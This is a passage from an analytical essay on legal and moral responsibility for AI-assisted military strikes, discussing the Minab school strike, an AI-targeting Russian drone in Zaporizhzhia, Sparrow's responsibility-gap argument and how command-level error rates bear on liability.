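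The role of AI is still in dispute. Bloomberg reported that Maven, the military's AI-enabled targeting software, had recommended the site, while the retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Both could be true. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reports that Anthropic's Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. Former officials told O'Connor that AI systems in the war had largely done what their programmers intended. If so, it is more useful to ask who decided how much checking a recommendation needed.

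The legal conclusions are unsettled too. Human Rights Watch argues that the military plainly failed to take all feasible precautions, which would be a violation even if nobody meant to hit a school. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). A criminal court would need stronger proof than that and would also have to establish what particular people knew.

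The records that could answer these questions probably exist, but US Central Command, which ran the war, also controls the inquiry. An outside general submitted a first version of the report in April, and the command has held it since, according to lawmakers cited in a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen) reported in July that military leaders had also not ordered the third stage of the usual damage assessment, a standard review of the intelligence behind a strike. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress publicly demanded the findings that same month. The Pentagon had still not released them by late November, almost nine months after the strike, although it had published a redacted report on the Kunduz strike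 in less than seven months.

### The drone in Zaporizhzhia, 2026

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) calls these the first civilian deaths Ukraine has documented from a Russian drone with an experimental AI targeting system. Investigators found an Nvidia minicomputer in the wreckage. Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026) reports that its object-recognition software was unencrypted and still readable.

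The wreckage is good evidence that the drone could recognise objects by itself, but weaker evidence of what it chose on that flight. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously*, writes that operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, that it flew without any link to them, and that it exploded near sheltering civilians after failing to clear a building. On that account, the software may have picked out a tank, but it did not choose the three people who died. They may have been killed because the drone hit an obstacle, as an ordinary missile might. Most of the public account comes from Ukrainian officials and specialists, through a New York Times investigation.

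The operators' decision to attack deserves at least as much attention as the software. A petrol station is normally a civilian object, and blowing up propane tanks in a city can kill anyone nearby. Unless the station was serving Russia's enemy in a way that made it a military target, the attack was unlawful before the drone took off. Even if the station was a lawful target, the planners had to weigh the danger to nearby civilians.

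Investigators can learn from the readable code which objects the designers trained the drone to find, but not who sent it to Zaporizhzhia, who approved the target or whether anyone checked for civilians. Any records of that are in Russia. Russia could also encrypt the code in the next version, which would protect its technology and keep investigators from learning what that drone was trained to find.

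### Does automation leave nobody responsible?

In 2007, the philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument that nobody can fairly be held responsible for deaths caused by an autonomous weapon. Its programmers cannot predict every choice it will make, the commander does not control those choices, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow thought a war could be just only if someone could fairly answer for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

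Castellanos-Jankiewicz makes a legal version of the argument. International criminal law depends on human intent tied to a specific attack, but the people who launch a drone into a jammed area may have chosen only a category of target. If the drone kills someone they did not expect it to, and nobody can reconstruct what it detected, a prosecution is unlikely. He proposes enforceable duties for states that field unpredictable weapons and liability for the companies that build them.

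The reply is that people still choose the weapon, the place, the time and the exceptions it may use, and they know at launch if they cannot predict what it will hit. Castellanos-Jankiewicz himself quotes Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, on an attack near Bakhmut in which ten drones killed at least two soldiers: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Anyone who launches a weapon on that understanding has little excuse if a civilian is in the area. Under Boulanin and colleagues' third condition, a state should not use a weapon if it cannot trace the weapon's effects back to people.

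Responsibility may be easier to establish further up the chain of command. Suppose a type of drone mistakenly kills a civilian once in every 50 launches. An officer who launches one can honestly expect that no civilian will die, but an official who approves 500 launches should expect about ten deaths. The chance that all 500 launches spare civilians is roughly one in 24,000. Article 30 of the Rome Statute covers consequences that a person knows "will occur in the ordinary course of events", which fits the official much better than the officer. The official could still argue that the law tolerates some accidental deaths, but would have to defend the error rate.

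In Kunduz, people made every important decision and the recordings survived, yet nobody faced trial, so removing the AI does not guarantee accountability. But investigators did identify the people who made the mistakes, which would have been much harder if software had chosen the building and kept no log. In Minab, the reported warnings suggest that people made choices that a command has so far kept the public from judging. Zaporizhzhia comes closest to Sparrow's case, but the main unknown there is who planned the attack.

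The reply has its own danger, because a government can satisfy a demand for a responsible human by blaming the most junior person involved. The battery's captain may have ten seconds to stop a bad shot, while the official who approved automatic mode had months to study its error rate. If the inquiry punishes only the captain, the next official has little reason to study the error rate more carefully.
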